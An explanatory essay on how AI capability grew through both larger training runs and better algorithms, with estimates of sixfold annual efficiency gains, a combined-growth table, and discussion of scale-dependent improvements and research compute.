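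A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 320 times as much compute as GPT-3's. That is within the 100 to 1,000 times that Gwern called for in 2020 as the next step, but he had also calculated that human-level prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Lukas Finnveden, who extrapolated GPT-3's test scores that year, thought near-perfect scores would probably take at least 100,000 times as much. Developers got much better results per operation than either had assumed.

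*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year. Models from different years, such as 2020 and 2025, are hard to compare because most tests are useful for only a few years before models do too well on them. Ho's team therefore gave every model an ability and every test a difficulty, and chose the numbers that best explained all the known scores at once. A model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. Two models that took no tests in common can then be compared through other models that share tests with both. The Epoch Capabilities Index works this way. The team used these abilities to compare how much compute it took to reach the same level in different years.

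Epoch had estimated in 2024 that the compute in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Taking the lower figure, the two trends combine like this:

| Years | Larger runs only | Better methods only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 6 times | 24 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 36 times | 576 times |
| 3 | 64 times | 216 times | 13,824 times |

After three years, a laboratory that bought more compute but kept its old methods would be 216 times behind, in effective compute, a rival that also improved its methods. Catching up to that level would take almost four more years of fourfold annual growth in compute, and the rival would have advanced further by then. "Scale alone" is therefore wrong as a description of how AI improved. Old methods might still reach the same results eventually with enough compute and text, but no company could afford to test this.

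The sixfold figure can't be a constant rate, though. If it were, the compute needed to match the largest GPT-3 model would have fallen by a factor of about 47,000 in the six years since its release, to 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is about a thirtieth of what OpenAI used for the smallest of its eight GPT-3 models, and it is hard to believe that anyone could match the largest with so little.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a likely reason, which is that many improvements help large models much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design saves only 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a company trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its methods from the year before would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, the company would report a gain of about three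 times. Testing the new methods at the previous year's smaller scale might have shown a gain of only 2.5 times. Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress therefore would not have occurred without bigger models.

Finding better methods takes a lot of compute too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in software as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental compute to the power 0.45, so ten times the experimental compute, with the same researchers, would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are rough guesses, but Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he thinks the size of a single training run is now a poor guide to a model's ability.

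Sutskever had told Musk something similar in 2017, and the idea is also part of the weak scaling hypothesis, which Gwern argued against. But the methods researchers found were mostly cheaper and better ways to train one general kind of network, rather than the separate modules that Gwern thought DeepMind expected to need.
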